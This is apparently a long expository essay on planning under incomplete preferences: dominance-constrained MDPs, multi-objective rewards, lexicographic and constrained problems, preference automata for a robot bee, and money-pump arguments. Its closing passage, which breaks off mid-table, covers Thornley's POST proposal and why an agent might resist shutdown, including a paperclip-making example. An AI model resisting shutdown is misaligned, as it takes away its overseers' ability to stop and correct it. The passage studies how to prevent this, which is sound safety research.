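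*Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) provides a basis for this. It formulates a decision problem with stochastic-dominance constraints as a linear program whose variables are the long-run frequencies of each state and action. In a goal–obstacle task, long-run frequencies record only where runs end. The search therefore needs separate variables for each step. Let xₜ(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. To test a policy A over the first H steps, the designer sets up the program as follows:

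1. At step 0, all the probability is in the start state.
2. At each later step, the probability in a state equals the total that flows into it from the step before, according to the transition probabilities.
3. At every step, the total probability in goal states is at least Gₜ(A), and the total in obstacle states is at most Oₜ(A).
4. Subject to these constraints, the program maximizes the sum of all the improvements over A, on both curves and at every step.

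Policy A satisfies the constraints itself, so the maximum is never negative. If it is zero, no policy dominates A within H steps. If it is positive, the solution describes a policy that does. In state s at step t, that policy takes action a with probability xₜ(s, a) divided by the sum of xₜ(s, ·) over all actions. The program would find an improvement on the careless path, because the short path already is one.

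The Russell–Norvig grid has 36 combinations of cell and direction plus two end states, so a search over 100 steps has about 3,800 variables. Ordinary software solves a problem of that size quickly. The search covers far more than the 262,144 policies with one fixed direction per cell, because it includes policies that choose at random or depend on the step number.

This breadth matters when the program finds an improvement. If the robot can't keep track of time, it may be unable to follow the policy the program found, and there may be no policy it can follow that dominates A. The designer also has to check whether the new policy hits more obstacles after step H. When the maximum is zero, little doubt remains. For example, if A has ended 99.9% of its runs by step H, any policy that dominates A has the same curves up to that point and can differ from A by at most 0.001 afterwards.

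## Using more than one number, or the order itself

Some orders, such as the one in the corridor task, have no scalar Markov reward that respects them. Even when one exists, the designer has to fix an exchange rate between the goals before she knows what the robot can achieve. She can instead keep several rewards separate, rank them by priority, or plan directly from the partial order.

### Keeping the rewards apart

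In a *multi-objective Markov decision process*, each step gives a list of rewards, one per objective, so each policy has a list of expected returns, called its value vector. Dominance works as before, with these returns as the statistics. The planner outputs a set of undominated policies, and the designer picks one after comparing their trade-offs.

Planners usually find such policies by trying many weighted sums of the rewards. For each sum, the planner multiplies each reward by a positive weight, adds them up and solves the single-reward problem. The optimal policy is always undominated, but some undominated policies aren't optimal under any weights.

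*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mining company with three possible sites. The first has only one mineral, the second has only another, and the third has both but less in total. Suppose the yields are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) tonnes. With weights w and 1 − w, the sites are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always worth at least 5, so the third never has the highest value, although neither of the others dominates it. A company that prefers the third site, perhaps to keep customers for both minerals, can't be using a weighted sum.

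On a plot of the two yields, the third site, at (4, 4), lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Weighted sums only find points on the upper-right edge of the *convex hull*, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points, so they never select the third site.

Allowing random choices removes the dents. If the company flips a coin between the first two sites, its expected yield is (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for runs of fixed length. When policies may randomize, the achievable value vectors form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents, so every undominated policy maximizes the weighted sum for some positive weights. Without randomization, some undominated policies may not maximize it for any weights.

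Whether the coin flip can replace the third site depends on what the owner cares about. Each day, the coin flip produces 10 tonnes of one mineral and none of the other. If she judges each day by the smaller of the two yields, the coin flip scores 0 and the third site scores 4. Randomizing can also be wrong in itself. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* mentions that choosing a patient's medical treatment at random may be inappropriate.

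A policy can also mix actions over time without randomizing. In an example that the survey adapts from D. J. White, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, always taking the third action has value (10, 10). Alternating between the first two has value of about (15.8, 14.2), which dominates (10, 10). A search limited to policies with one fixed action per state can therefore miss better ones.

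Sometimes the best action depends on what the agent has already collected. Suppose only the smaller of two totals counts, and the last action adds either (4, 4) or (0, 5). An agent that already has (3, 3) should take (4, 4), which brings its totals to (7, 7). An agent that has (5, 0) should take (0, 5), because (5, 5) has a higher minimum than (9, 4).

### Getting more control than weights provide

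Weighted sums give the designer poor control even when they can reach every undominated policy. Qiu and colleagues use an example with two actions, worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Every mixture of the two is undominated, and its values add up to 1, so all the mixtures tie when the weights are equal. With any other weights, one of the pure actions wins, so a planner that tries a thousand random weights will return almost only the two pure actions. This is why *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) describes weighted sums as recovering only the corners of the undominated set, and proposes a method that covers the set more densely.

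Qiu and colleagues recommend *Tchebycheff scalarization* instead. For each objective, the planner finds the best value that any policy can achieve and measures how far a given policy falls short of it. It multiplies each shortfall by a weight and looks for the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is as small as possible. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to each shortfall.)

In the example with two actions, the best achievable value is 0.8 on both objectives. A policy that takes the second action with probability q falls short by 0.6(1 − q) on the first objective and by 0.6q on the second. If these shortfalls are weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, the larger weighted shortfall is smallest at q = 0.7, where the two are equal. Each choice of weights selects a different mixture. The method also works without randomness. With equal weights, the mining company's largest shortfall is 10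 tonnes at either of the first two sites and 6 tonnes at the third, so the method selects the third site.

However, the method can return a policy even when another does equally well on one objective and better on the other. This can't happen if only one policy achieves the minimum. Qiu and colleagues give learning algorithms for which the amount of data required grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error. After exploring the environment once, one of these algorithms can compute a policy for any weights. The algorithms apply only to policies that may randomize, and an efficient algorithm for deterministic policies remains an open question.

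*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that the undominated set often contains infinitely many policies, especially when they can randomize. A planner can keep a smaller *coverage set*, which contains at least one best policy for every utility the designer might turn out to have. It can also keep fewer policies by accepting a small error. If two objectives range from 0 to 1 and an error of 0.01 is acceptable on each, 100 policies are enough. With three such objectives, 10,000 are enough.

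The result also depends on which objectives the designer lists. In the running example, no weighting of the goal and obstacle scores selects the middle path, but adding a separate objective for "goal by step 4" would select it.

### Unanimity among utilities

Dubra and colleagues proved that a set of utilities can also represent an incomplete preference exactly, including which pairs of lotteries it leaves unranked. Their continuity axiom requires that if each lottery in one converging sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the limit of the first sequence is at least as good as the limit of the second. Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom, it doesn't require a break-even lottery, so the goal–obstacle order satisfies it.

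For that order, the set contains two utilities for each step t. One gives 1 for reaching a goal by step t, and the other gives −1 for hitting an obstacle by step t. Policy A is at least as good as policy B exactly when B does not score higher on any of these utilities. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets an incomplete preference as the agreement among a family of complete ones. This is like a committee that ranks two options only when no member objects.

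Different committees can have the same unanimous preference. For example, adding a member whose utility is a positively weighted sum of the others' utilities changes nothing, because she never objects to what all the others accept. Dubra and colleagues prove that two committees represent the same preference exactly when the same utilities can be built from each by taking positively weighted sums, adding constants and taking limits.

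Dubra and colleagues contrast their result with Aumann's earlier approach of finding a single utility that respects the order. They construct such a utility by scaling down the committee's utilities so that their sum is finite, then adding them up. A Tiered Reward with three levels is a sum of this kind, in which the discount factor scales down the utilities. Maximizing the sum yields an undominated option, but one cannot reconstruct the original preference from the sum. The full committee preserves the preference and all the undominated options.

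The theorem doesn't guarantee a short list of utilities. The goal–obstacle order needs infinitely many if runs can last forever, so in practice a planner has to stop at some step. The list also doesn't explain why its utilities disagree. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) points out that when the probabilities are a matter of judgment, gaps can come from incomplete beliefs, incomplete tastes or both. A designer should measure the floor if she is unsure how slippery it is, but she has to think about her values if she is unsure how bad a collision is.

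### Minimum levels on several rewards

Several rewards can also express tasks that a single reward can't. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, sets a minimum for each reward and calls a policy feasible if its expected return on every reward reaches that reward's minimum. The designer defines a task by giving a set of acceptable policies and a set of unacceptable ones, and the rewards should make exactly the acceptable ones feasible.

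This solves the corridor task, in which the robot has to keep left in exactly one of two corridors. Each time the robot keeps left, the first reward is 1 and the second is −1. The minimum levels are 0.5 and −1.5, and γ is 0.9.

| Policy | First return | Second return | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | 1 | −1 | yes |
| Right, then left | 0.9 | −0.9 | yes |
| Left both times | 1.9 | −1.9 | no, second too low |
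| Right both times | 0 | 0 | no, first too low |

Miura proves that suitable rewards exist if and only if no unacceptable policy has the same discounted visit counts as some mixture of acceptable ones. A single reward with a minimum level also requires that no mixture of unacceptable policies has the same counts as a mixture of acceptable ones. The corridor task does not meet this second condition, because a coin flip between the two acceptable policies has the same visit counts as a coin flip between the other two.

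If all the listed policies are deterministic, several rewards suffice unless an acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. A deterministic policy's visit counts are at a corner of the set of achievable counts, so no mixture of other achievable counts can equal them. For each unacceptable policy, the designer can therefore find a reward and a minimum level that exclude it and keep all the acceptable ones.

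The guarantee covers only the policies on the list. Suppose a robot flips a coin and then keeps left both times or right both times. Its expected returns are 0.95 and −0.95, so its policy is feasible, but it fails the task on every run. Algorithms for problems with minimum levels often return policies that randomize, so the designer would have to forbid randomizing or let the robot remember which side it took.

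The number of rewards may also be large. Miura's upper limit is one reward per unacceptable policy. In the Russell–Norvig grid with two acceptable policies, that is more than 262,000 rewards. One reward can often exclude many policies at once, but the paper gives no algorithm for finding a small set of rewards. It also leaves open which sets of policies a designer can specify as the undominated ones under several rewards.

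### Ranking the objectives

A *lexicographic order* ranks options by the first objective and uses the next only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues start from Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that a list of utilities compared in this way can represent any preference that satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, even if it violates continuity. The theorem doesn't specify the list's length, so they look for a simple condition under which two utilities are enough.

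Under their condition, *Safety First*, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery, meaning one with no chance of that outcome. Preferences among safe lotteries still satisfy continuity. It follows that the person compares lotteries first by the probability of avoiding that outcome.

Suppose policy A has a 3% chance of the unsafe outcome and policy B has a 5% chance. Independence lets us remove the 3% chance they share from the comparison. The rest of A is then completely safe, but the rest of B still has about a 2% chance of the unsafe outcome. By Safety First, A is better, whatever else the two policies achieve. If the chances of the unsafe outcome are equal, we compare the remaining safe lotteries by ordinary expected utility.

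To get rewards for individual steps, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called memorylessness. Adding the same event to the front of two futures either leaves their ranking unchanged or, if the event ends the run, makes them equal. An unsafe event ends the run and has utility (−1, 0). For an event e that doesn't end the run, followed by a future τ,

u(e, then τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) · r(e) + γ(e) · u₂(τ))

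The first number is minus the probability of an unsafe ending, so 1 + u₁(τ), which multiplies the current reward, is the probability that the rest of the run is safe. Suppose a step pays 5, γ is 0.9, and the future has utility (−0.1, 8). The total is (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 8) = (−0.1, 11.7), where the first 0.9 is 1 + u₁(τ) and the second is γ. The reward of 5 counts as 4.5 because an unsafe ending cancels everything the agent earned before it.

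In their example, the agent has four steps on a small map. Leaving a green, red or blue state carries a 0.1 probability of an unsafe event, and gray states give rewards of different sizes. From the green state, the best policy is to go left, which is safer, and give up the high rewards on the right. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so the agent goes right to collect more reward. The agent has to track both numbers, safety and reward, because it would go the wrong way from green if it considered only reward, and couldn't choose a direction from red if it considered only safety.

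Planning research also uses a lexicographic rule for tasks with dead ends, which are states from which the agent can't reach the goal. If every step has a cost, any chance of getting stuck forever makes the expected cost infinite, so expected cost alone can't separate a good policy from a bad one. The lexicographic rule first maximizes the probability of reaching the goal. Among the policies that tie, it picks the one with the lowest expected cost over the runs that succeed. Shakerinava and colleagues mention achieving a goal first and minimizing time second as a common practical example.

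### The price of a strict priority

Both rules fill every gap in the partial order, but they can fill the same gap in opposite ways. Among the five policies in the running example, Safety First selects waiting, the only one with no risk of hitting an obstacle. The dead-end rule selects the long path, which has the highest chance of success, and ranks waiting last. Neither rule contradicts the goal–obstacle order, but both may tie policies that it ranks, for example when two policies differ only in how soon they hit an obstacle.

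A designer who uses a lexicographic rule doesn't have to choose an exchange rate, but only because the rule sets it to an extreme. Under Safety First, a path with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting an obstacle ranks below standing still. Under the dead-end rule, a route with a 0.971 chance of success ranks above the long path even if that route takes 600 steps instead of six. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives which can't be traded off may be less common in practice. They also note that an ordinary scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. In the running example, a high enough exchange rate already makes waiting the best choice.

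Strict priorities also cause trouble in learning. An agent that estimates risks from experience almost never finds two of them exactly equal, so the second objective hardly ever matters. One remedy is to treat small differences as ties, but this can create cycles. Suppose a difference of up to one percentage point in risk counts as a tie, and three routes have these numbers:

| Route | Risk | Chance of success |
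|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0% | 0.90 |
| B | 3.8% | 0.93 |
| C | 4.6% | 0.95 |

B beats A and C beats B because the risks in each pair count as tied, so the chance of success decides. But A beats C because it is 1.6 points safer, which completes a cycle. The designer can avoid the cycle by comparing every route's risk with that of the safest route available. Only A and B are within one point of the lowest risk, and the agent chooses B because it has the better chance of success.

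### Limits instead of priorities

In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the agent maximizes one objective while keeping others within limits. For example, the designer might cap the obstacle risk at 5% and ask for the highest goal score. With γ = 0.9, the best policy in the running example takes the short path two times in seven and the long path otherwise. Its goal score is 0.58, compared with 0.52 for the long path alone. Its average risk is exactly 5%, but the risk is 10% whenever the robot takes the short path.

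The best policy can also depend on how often the robot starts in each room. If it usually starts in a room with a completely safe route, it can take large risks in another room and still keep the average within the limit. If it starts in that other room more often, it has to be more careful there, even though nothing in the room has changed.

Lexicographic problems don't have these two defects. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite lexicographic problem always has a policy that takes one fixed action in each state and is best from every starting state. They attribute the difference to the fact that a lexicographic order violates only the continuity axiom, while a constrained problem also violates independence. Their proof assumes that delay shrinks every number in the list. The safety number in the formula above doesn't shrink with delay, so applying the theorem to Safety First requires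 a further argument when runs have no time limit.

A limit on risk can express a moderate attitude to risk that a strict priority on safety can't. When a risk-free policy exists, a limit of zero and a strict priority give the same result. When none exists, no policy satisfies the limit, but the strict priority still selects the safest policy available.

### From unranked goals to unranked policies

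All the methods so far need numerical rewards. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, start from a partial order over outcomes. Their example is Bob's garden, where a robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its battery lasts 12 steps, rain prevents pollination, and the bee has to hide whenever a bird enters its cell. Bob distinguishes four outcomes:

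- *Best*: the bee pollinates tulips first and then at least one other type.
- *Two types*: it pollinates two types, starting with daisies or orchids.
- *Tulips only*: it pollinates tulips and nothing else.
- *Worst*: it pollinates only daisies, only orchids or nothing.

Bob ranks "two types" and "tulips only" between the best and worst outcomes, but he doesn't rank them against each other.

These outcomes depend on the order of events, so the bee's current position isn't enough to tell which one it has achieved. The designer writes each outcome as a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "no daisies until tulips". *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, the 2024 extension of this work, gives a procedure for turning the formulas into a *preference automaton*, a small memory whose state is updated as events occur to track which formulas the run satisfies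 so far. The automaton includes a graph that records which groups of states are better than which others, whereas an ordinary automaton marks some of its states as successes.

The extension also allows a run to satisfy several formulas at once, which can produce unintended rankings. The procedure compares runs by the best formulas they satisfy, and one run is at least as good as another if each of its best formulas is at least as good as some best formula of the other. Suppose the designer lists "visit A" and "visit B" as unranked goals. A run that visits only A then counts as *better* than a run that visits both. The first run is at least as good as the second because both satisfy "visit A", but the second is not at least as good as the first because "visit B" is not at least as good as "visit A". The designer can prevent this by adding "visit A and B" as a separate goal and ranking it above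 the other two. Bob's four outcomes never overlap, so the problem doesn't arise in the garden.

The next step extends the order from outcomes to policies, which produce a spread of outcomes. The planner picks a family of outcome sets. One policy dominates another if it is at least as likely to end in every set of the family and more likely to end in at least one. The extension compares three families:

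- The *strong* ordering uses every set that contains, along with any outcome, everything better than it.
- The *weak* ordering uses one set per outcome, containing that outcome and everything better.
- The *weak\** ordering also uses one set per outcome, containing everything except that outcome and whatever is worse.

If the outcomes have a complete ranking, as in the goal–obstacle rule, all three orderings agree. They differ in the garden, and the weak and weak\* orderings can even contradict each other. The table adapts an example from the extension. Policy X ends in "two types" half the time, "tulips only" 30% of the time and the worst outcome 20% of the time. Policy Y ends in the best outcome 30% of the time, "two types" 20% of the time and the worst outcome half the time.

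| Set of outcomes | X | Y | Orderings that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 0.3 | weak, strong |
| Best, two types | 0.5 | 0.5 | all three |
| Best, tulips only | 0.3 | 0.3 | all three |
| Everything except worst | 0.8 | 0.5 | weak\*, strong |

The weak ordering ranks Y above X, the weak\* ordering ranks X above Y, and the strong ordering leaves them unranked. If Bob's worst outcome has utility 0, Y's expected utility minus X's is 0.3 × (best − two types − tulips only). So Y is better for him if the best outcome is worth more than the two middle ones combined, and X is better if it is worth less, but his partial order doesn't determine which is true.

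The strong ordering ranks two policies only when everyone who shares Bob's order of outcomes would agree. The weak ordering amounts to assuming that the best outcome is worth at least as much as the two middle ones together, and the weak\* ordering to assuming that it is worth at most as much. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* correctly presents both as less conservative ways to compare policies, but a designer should check that she accepts the assumption behind the one she uses, because it fills gaps in her preferences just as a reward would.

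The strong ordering uses more sets than the others. In the garden example, it uses four and the others use three. With ten unranked outcomes between the best and the worst, it would use 1,024 and the others would use 11.

### What the bee does

To find a policy, the planner combines the environment with the preference automaton, so that each state records both the situation in the garden and the bee's progress. Each set in the family then gives one objective: maximize the probability of ending in that set. Any undominated policy in this multi-objective problem is also undominated under the chosen ordering, so existing multi-objective solvers can find one.

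Rahmani and colleagues solved the problem with 100 random weightings of the objectives, and the 2024 extension used 1,000 for each ordering. These are three of the results under the weak ordering, for a bee whose movements never fail:

| Weights on "best", "best or two types", "best or tulips only" | Best | Two types | Tulips only | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.742, 0.208, 0.050 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.547 | 0.021 |
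| 0.428, 0.223, 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.011 | 0.741 | 0.009 |
| 0.141, 0.541, 0.318 | 0.068 | 0.806 | 0.119 | 0.007 |

No weighting raises the chance of the best outcome above about 0.24, because reaching that outcome takes all 12 steps and fails if rain or the bird interrupts the bee. Another policy, from the 2022 paper, reaches "two types" with a probability that rounds to 1. Bob can therefore choose near certainty of one middle outcome, or a policy that usually ends in the other middle outcome and sometimes in the best one, and his order ranks neither option above the other.

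Unreliable movement changes which outcome the bee aims for, even though Bob's preferences and the weights stay the same. With equal weights under the weak ordering, the reliable bee ends in "tulips only" 70% of the time and in the best outcome 24% of the time. When its moves succeed only 70% of the time, it switches to "two types", where it ends 82% of the time, and its chance of the best outcome falls below 1%.

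In each run the planner still maximizes one number. An outcome's value is the sum of the weights on the sets that contain it. With equal weights under the weak ordering, the best outcome is worth 1, each middle outcome 1/3 and the worst 0. The middle outcomes are worth 1/2 under the strong ordering and 2/3 under the weak\* ordering. This explains why the unreliable bee's chance of the best outcome falls from 0.008 to 0.002 to 0.000 across the three orderings. The random weights mostly produce corner policies and few of the mixtures between them, which is the usual limitation of weighted sums.

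None of the sampled policies dominated another. The theory guarantees this for positive weights, so the result is mainly a check on the software. The experiment covers one simulated garden and doesn't test whether people with Bob's preferences would be happy with the policies.

The garden alone has 10,460 states, and adding the automaton as memory raises this to 36,649. In 2022, building both models for the unreliable bee took about 40 minutes. The 2024 version took about five seconds on a somewhat faster computer, so most of the improvement probably came from better software. Adding goals still takes a lot of computation, because each new formula can multiply the number of automaton states.

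### Which method fits which preference

The costs below assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities. If the agent has to learn them, every method also needs data.

| What the designer can say | Method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll choose the weights later, and only averages matter." | Several rewards with weighted sums | One ordinary planning problem per choice of weights |
| "I want a balance, or the robot may not randomize." | Tchebycheff scalarization or the full undominated set | The set grows quickly with each objective, and deterministic policies may need memory |
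| "These policies are acceptable and those aren't." | Minimum levels on several rewards | Up to one reward per unacceptable policy |
| "No amount of speed makes up for any extra risk." | Lexicographic order | About one ordinary planning problem per objective |
| "Keep the risk below 5%." | Constrained problem | One linear program, whose solution may randomize |
| "I can't rank some outcomes, and they depend on the order of events." | Preference automaton | States multiply with each formula, and the strong ordering can need exponentially many objectives |

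Enlarging the state is enough for the corridor task but not for Bob's garden. The added memory lets the planner recognize the four outcomes, but the planner still needs either several objectives or a decision from Bob about what each outcome is worth.

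## Choosing one policy among the undominated

In the running example, dominance removes only the careless path. Short, middle, long and waiting remain, and the robot can follow only one of them. If nobody chooses, the robot stands still, which has the same result as choosing to wait.

### Four ways to choose

A designer can fix an exchange rate between the goals in advance, let a person pick from the undominated policies, add a second rule such as a cap on obstacle risk, or choose at random. All four methods involve a value judgment, but who makes it depends on the method.

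| Method | What the robot does | Who makes the value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed exchange rate (Tiered Reward, γ = 0.9) | Short below about 3.3, long up to about 32, waiting above that, never middle | The designer, before she sees the options |
| A person picks from the list | Any of the four | Whoever sees the list |
| Obstacle risk of at most 8%, then the best chance of reaching the goal by step 4 | Middle | Whoever sets the cap and the tie-breaker |
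| Obstacle risk of at most 5%, then the best eventual chance of reaching the goal | Long | Whoever sets the cap and the tie-breaker |
| Obstacle risk of at most 2% | Waiting | Whoever sets the cap |
| Equal lottery | Each policy a quarter of the time | Whoever draws up the list |

A fixed rate works without supervision and applies the same standard in every building. But the designer has to decide how bad an obstacle is before she knows the choice is between a 10% risk and a 3% risk.

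Someone who sees the list knows what is at stake, and can pick the middle path because a delivery is due at step 4. Having a person choose takes their time at every decision, and it only works if the list is short. The person who chooses may not be the one the robot runs into. If the person choosing can't rank the short path against the long one, seeing the numbers may not help.

A cap suits organizations in which a safety officer sets the limits and somebody else runs the robots. It should supplement the dominance test rather than replace it. Suppose another path has the same final chances as the long path and hits its obstacles just as soon, but reaches the goal later, at step 9. If the robot compares only final chances, the two paths tie and it may take the slower one, which the long path dominates.

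The equal lottery reaches the goal 70% of the time and hits an obstacle 5% of the time. Its odds depend on how the planner lists the policies. If the planner counts waiting in the hall and waiting by the door as two policies, the robot stands still 40% of the time instead of 25%. A lottery between undominated options can also be dominated. If the mining company's third site yielded six tonnes of each mineral, it would dominate a coin flip between the other two, which yields five of each on average. In the running example, no policy or mixture dominates the equal lottery.

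### How wide the gaps are

A gap in someone's preferences can remain after a small improvement to one of the options, as the clarinettist's did when the lawyer's salary rose. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) imagines being torn between pistachio and mint ice cream, whether or not the mint has chocolate chips. If the mint had raisins instead, he would choose the pistachio. His gap is *local* because a big enough change closes it, whereas a *global* gap remains whatever the change.

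The goal–obstacle rule leaves the short and long paths unranked in many more cases than most people would. Suppose the long path is certain to hit an obstacle at step 6. The rule still doesn't rank the short path above it, because the short path has a 10% chance of hitting an obstacle by step 2 and the long path has none. Almost any designer would readily choose the short path. Since a designer can easily rank many of the pairs that the rule leaves open, there is good reason to show her the list of undominated policies before turning to a lottery.

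Philosophers disagree about the pairs she still can't rank. Ruth Chang argues that two options can be *on a par*, meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. On this view, a person can weigh short against long and reasonably settle on either. If the two options were incomparable, weighing them would give her no basis for choosing. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* discusses another reading of the clarinet example, on which the person's preference is indeterminate rather than incomplete.

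Rational choice is still possible under all of these readings. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out when arguments from small improvements reveal incompleteness, and conclude that these arguments needn't reveal any problem for rational choice.

### Swapping down to a dominated policy

Picking arbitrarily between unranked options does no harm if it happens once. It can do harm if the agent does it repeatedly.

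Suppose the robot's route forks twice. At the first fork it can take the short path or drive on. At the second, one step later, it can take the long path or the careless path. A robot that treats unranked options as interchangeable may drive on, because the long path is no worse than the short one. It may then take the careless path, because that is no worse than the long one. It ends up on the careless path even though the short path dominates it. This can happen even when each choice seems harmless, because incomparability isn't transitive.

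Philosophers call such a sequence a *money pump* because a dealer could charge for the swaps. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, credits this money pump to Chang. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses a stronger version to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

Gustafsson concedes that nothing forces the robot onto the careless path, since it could take the long one. But he thinks that driving on and then taking the careless path is irrational as a sequence, so at least one of the two choices must be a mistake. At the second fork the short path is out of reach, and he holds that an agent should consider only what it can still get. The mistake must therefore be driving on. This suggests a principle of precaution, that an agent shouldn't give up an option for a later choice that could leave it with something worse and can't leave it with anything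 better.

An agent that follows this principle can still lose out. Suppose the robot has the short path and knows that it will get up to four offers, ending with the first one it accepts:

1. a worn short path, with 0.89 on goals and 0.11 on obstacles
2. the careless path
3. the long path
4. a worn long path, with 0.96 on goals and 0.04 on obstacles

The robot works backward from the last offer.

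- At offer 4 it might accept, because the worn long path and the short path are incomparable.
- At offer 3, refusing could therefore leave it with the worn long path, which is worse than the long path, and couldn't bring anything better. Precaution tells it to accept.
- At offer 2, the choice is in effect between careless and long. They are incomparable, so it might take careless.
- At offer 1, refusing could leave it with the careless path, which is worse than the worn short path, and couldn't bring anything better. Precaution tells it to accept.

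The robot ends up with the worn short path, although it could have kept the original by refusing all four offers.

### Two replies

The robot could commit to a whole policy at the start. It would compare complete trips, rule out the careless one, pick the short or the long one, and follow that plan at each fork. Gustafsson examines six versions of this idea and rejects them all. The mildest requires the agent to keep to its plan unless it prefers to depart. He grants that this would block the four-offer pump if rationality required it. But he sees nothing irrational in departing from the plan when the agent has no preference for keeping to it, since by the second fork the lost chance of a short path is a sunk cost.

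Thornley's 2023 reply is that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. At the second fork, the robot has turned down the short path, so it can't take the careless one. In the four-offer case, a robot that has turned down the long path won't accept the worn one, so it can safely turn down every offer.

Thornley also shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and the agent foresees the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the rule excluded the careless path and the robot preferred careless to long. The robot prefers short to careless, so by transitivity it would also prefer short to long. It would have foreseen that driving on could only lead to a worse path, so it would have taken the short one.

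John Wentworth has suggested a simpler policy of swapping only for something strictly better. It fails when the offers come in the opposite order. Suppose the robot starts with the careless path and can swap it for the long path, then swap the long path for the short one. It refuses the long path because it isn't strictly better than the careless one, and so never gets the short path. Thornley raises this kind of case against Wentworth, but Thornley's own rule doesn't prevent the failure either, because a robot that keeps the careless path hasn't yet turned anything down. To avoid the failure, the robot also has to look ahead, as it would if it compared whole trips at the start.

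### Re-planning midway

Many robots re-plan as they go, treating their current position as a new start and working out the best options from there. At the second fork, such a robot sees only long and careless, and neither dominates the other. The commitment therefore has no effect unless the robot still remembers its original plan after re-planning, and Thornley's rule has no effect unless the robot still remembers the options it passed up.

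Committing to one path and following Thornley's rule differ when something unexpected happens. Suppose the robot passes the first fork and then finds the long path flooded. A robot committed to the long path has no instructions for this. A robot with Thornley's rule can take any remaining option that isn't worse than the short path, such as waiting. But if it can't stop and only the careless path is left, the rule forbids everything. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the robot knows its options in advance, so the designer has to add an exception. She should also let the robot remove an option from its list if it learns that the option was never available.

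A robot that maximizes a Tiered Reward needs neither safeguard, but its designer has to set an exchange rate. If the robot plans correctly and uses the same reward at every fork, it will never end up on the careless path when it could have taken the short one.

She cares less about the dispute over rationality than about whether the robot can follow the rule, and storing a list of rejected options is easy. Thornley also disputes a broader claim, common in writing on AI safety, that theorems show that any agent which doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. He reviews the theorems usually cited and finds that none of them shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies, and the complete class theorem, which is, assumes complete preferences. Some commenters objected that theorems about coherent agents obviously exist. That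 is a fair complaint about his title, but it doesn't identify a theorem that proves the claim he disputes.

### When information removes a preference

Caspar Hare's paper "Take the Sugar" raises a different problem for incomplete preferences. In its example, someone can't rank two prizes. A coin flip has decided which prize goes in which of two closed boxes, and one box also contains a dollar. Should she take the box with the dollar?

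Suppose a coin flip has decided which of two doors leads the robot to the short path and which to the long one. Someone has swept the path behind the left door, which makes it slightly safer. Both doors give the robot an even chance of either path, but going left adds the benefit of the sweeping, so the curves for going left dominate those for going right. But if the robot knew how the coin had landed, it would have no preference between the doors, because sweeping either path still leaves it incomparable with the other.

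*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences must violate either transitivity or the *Never Worse Principle*, which says that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. The goal–obstacle rule keeps transitivity but violates the principle, because it ranks the right door below the left even though the right door never does worse, whichever way the coin landed. Violating the principle seems the better choice for a designer, since over a thousand deliveries the robots that go left will hit fewer obstacles.

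### Gaps in the agent's own preferences

So far, the gaps have been in the designer's preferences. She can't rank short against long, but her robot can still have complete preferences if she gives it a Tiered Reward. An agent's preferences can also have gaps, even where its designer has a clear preference. Thornley wants to create such gaps deliberately so that people can shut agents down. He presented an earlier version of the idea in *The shutdown problem*.

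An agent has a reason to prevent its shutdown if it expects to achieve more by running longer, and a reason to cause it if it expects to do better by stopping. If its preferences are complete, it lacks both reasons only when the two outcomes are exactly equal, and any small improvement to one of them breaks the tie. If its preferences are incomplete, there can be a gap between the outcomes, so that it prefers neither even after one improves slightly.

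Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. Such an agent has preferences between many runs that end in shutdown at the same time, but none between runs that end at different times. These gaps in its preferences are global, meaning that no improvement to a run, however large, makes the agent prefer it to one of a different length. He defines preference by behavior, so an agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

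Thornley argues that the agent would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. In realistic settings, he says, either choice only changes the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. From POST and some further conditions he derives *Neutrality*, which says that the agent never gives up anything it values just to shift probability between lengths. One of those conditions is that an agent won't give anything up to influence a lottery if it has no preference between the possible outcomes. For example, if a wheel decides which free ice cream you get and you don't prefer any flavor to another, you won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel.

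In his main example, an agent cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a longer run more likely.

| | Paperclips if the run lasts 1 step | Paperclips if it lasts 2 steps | Average |
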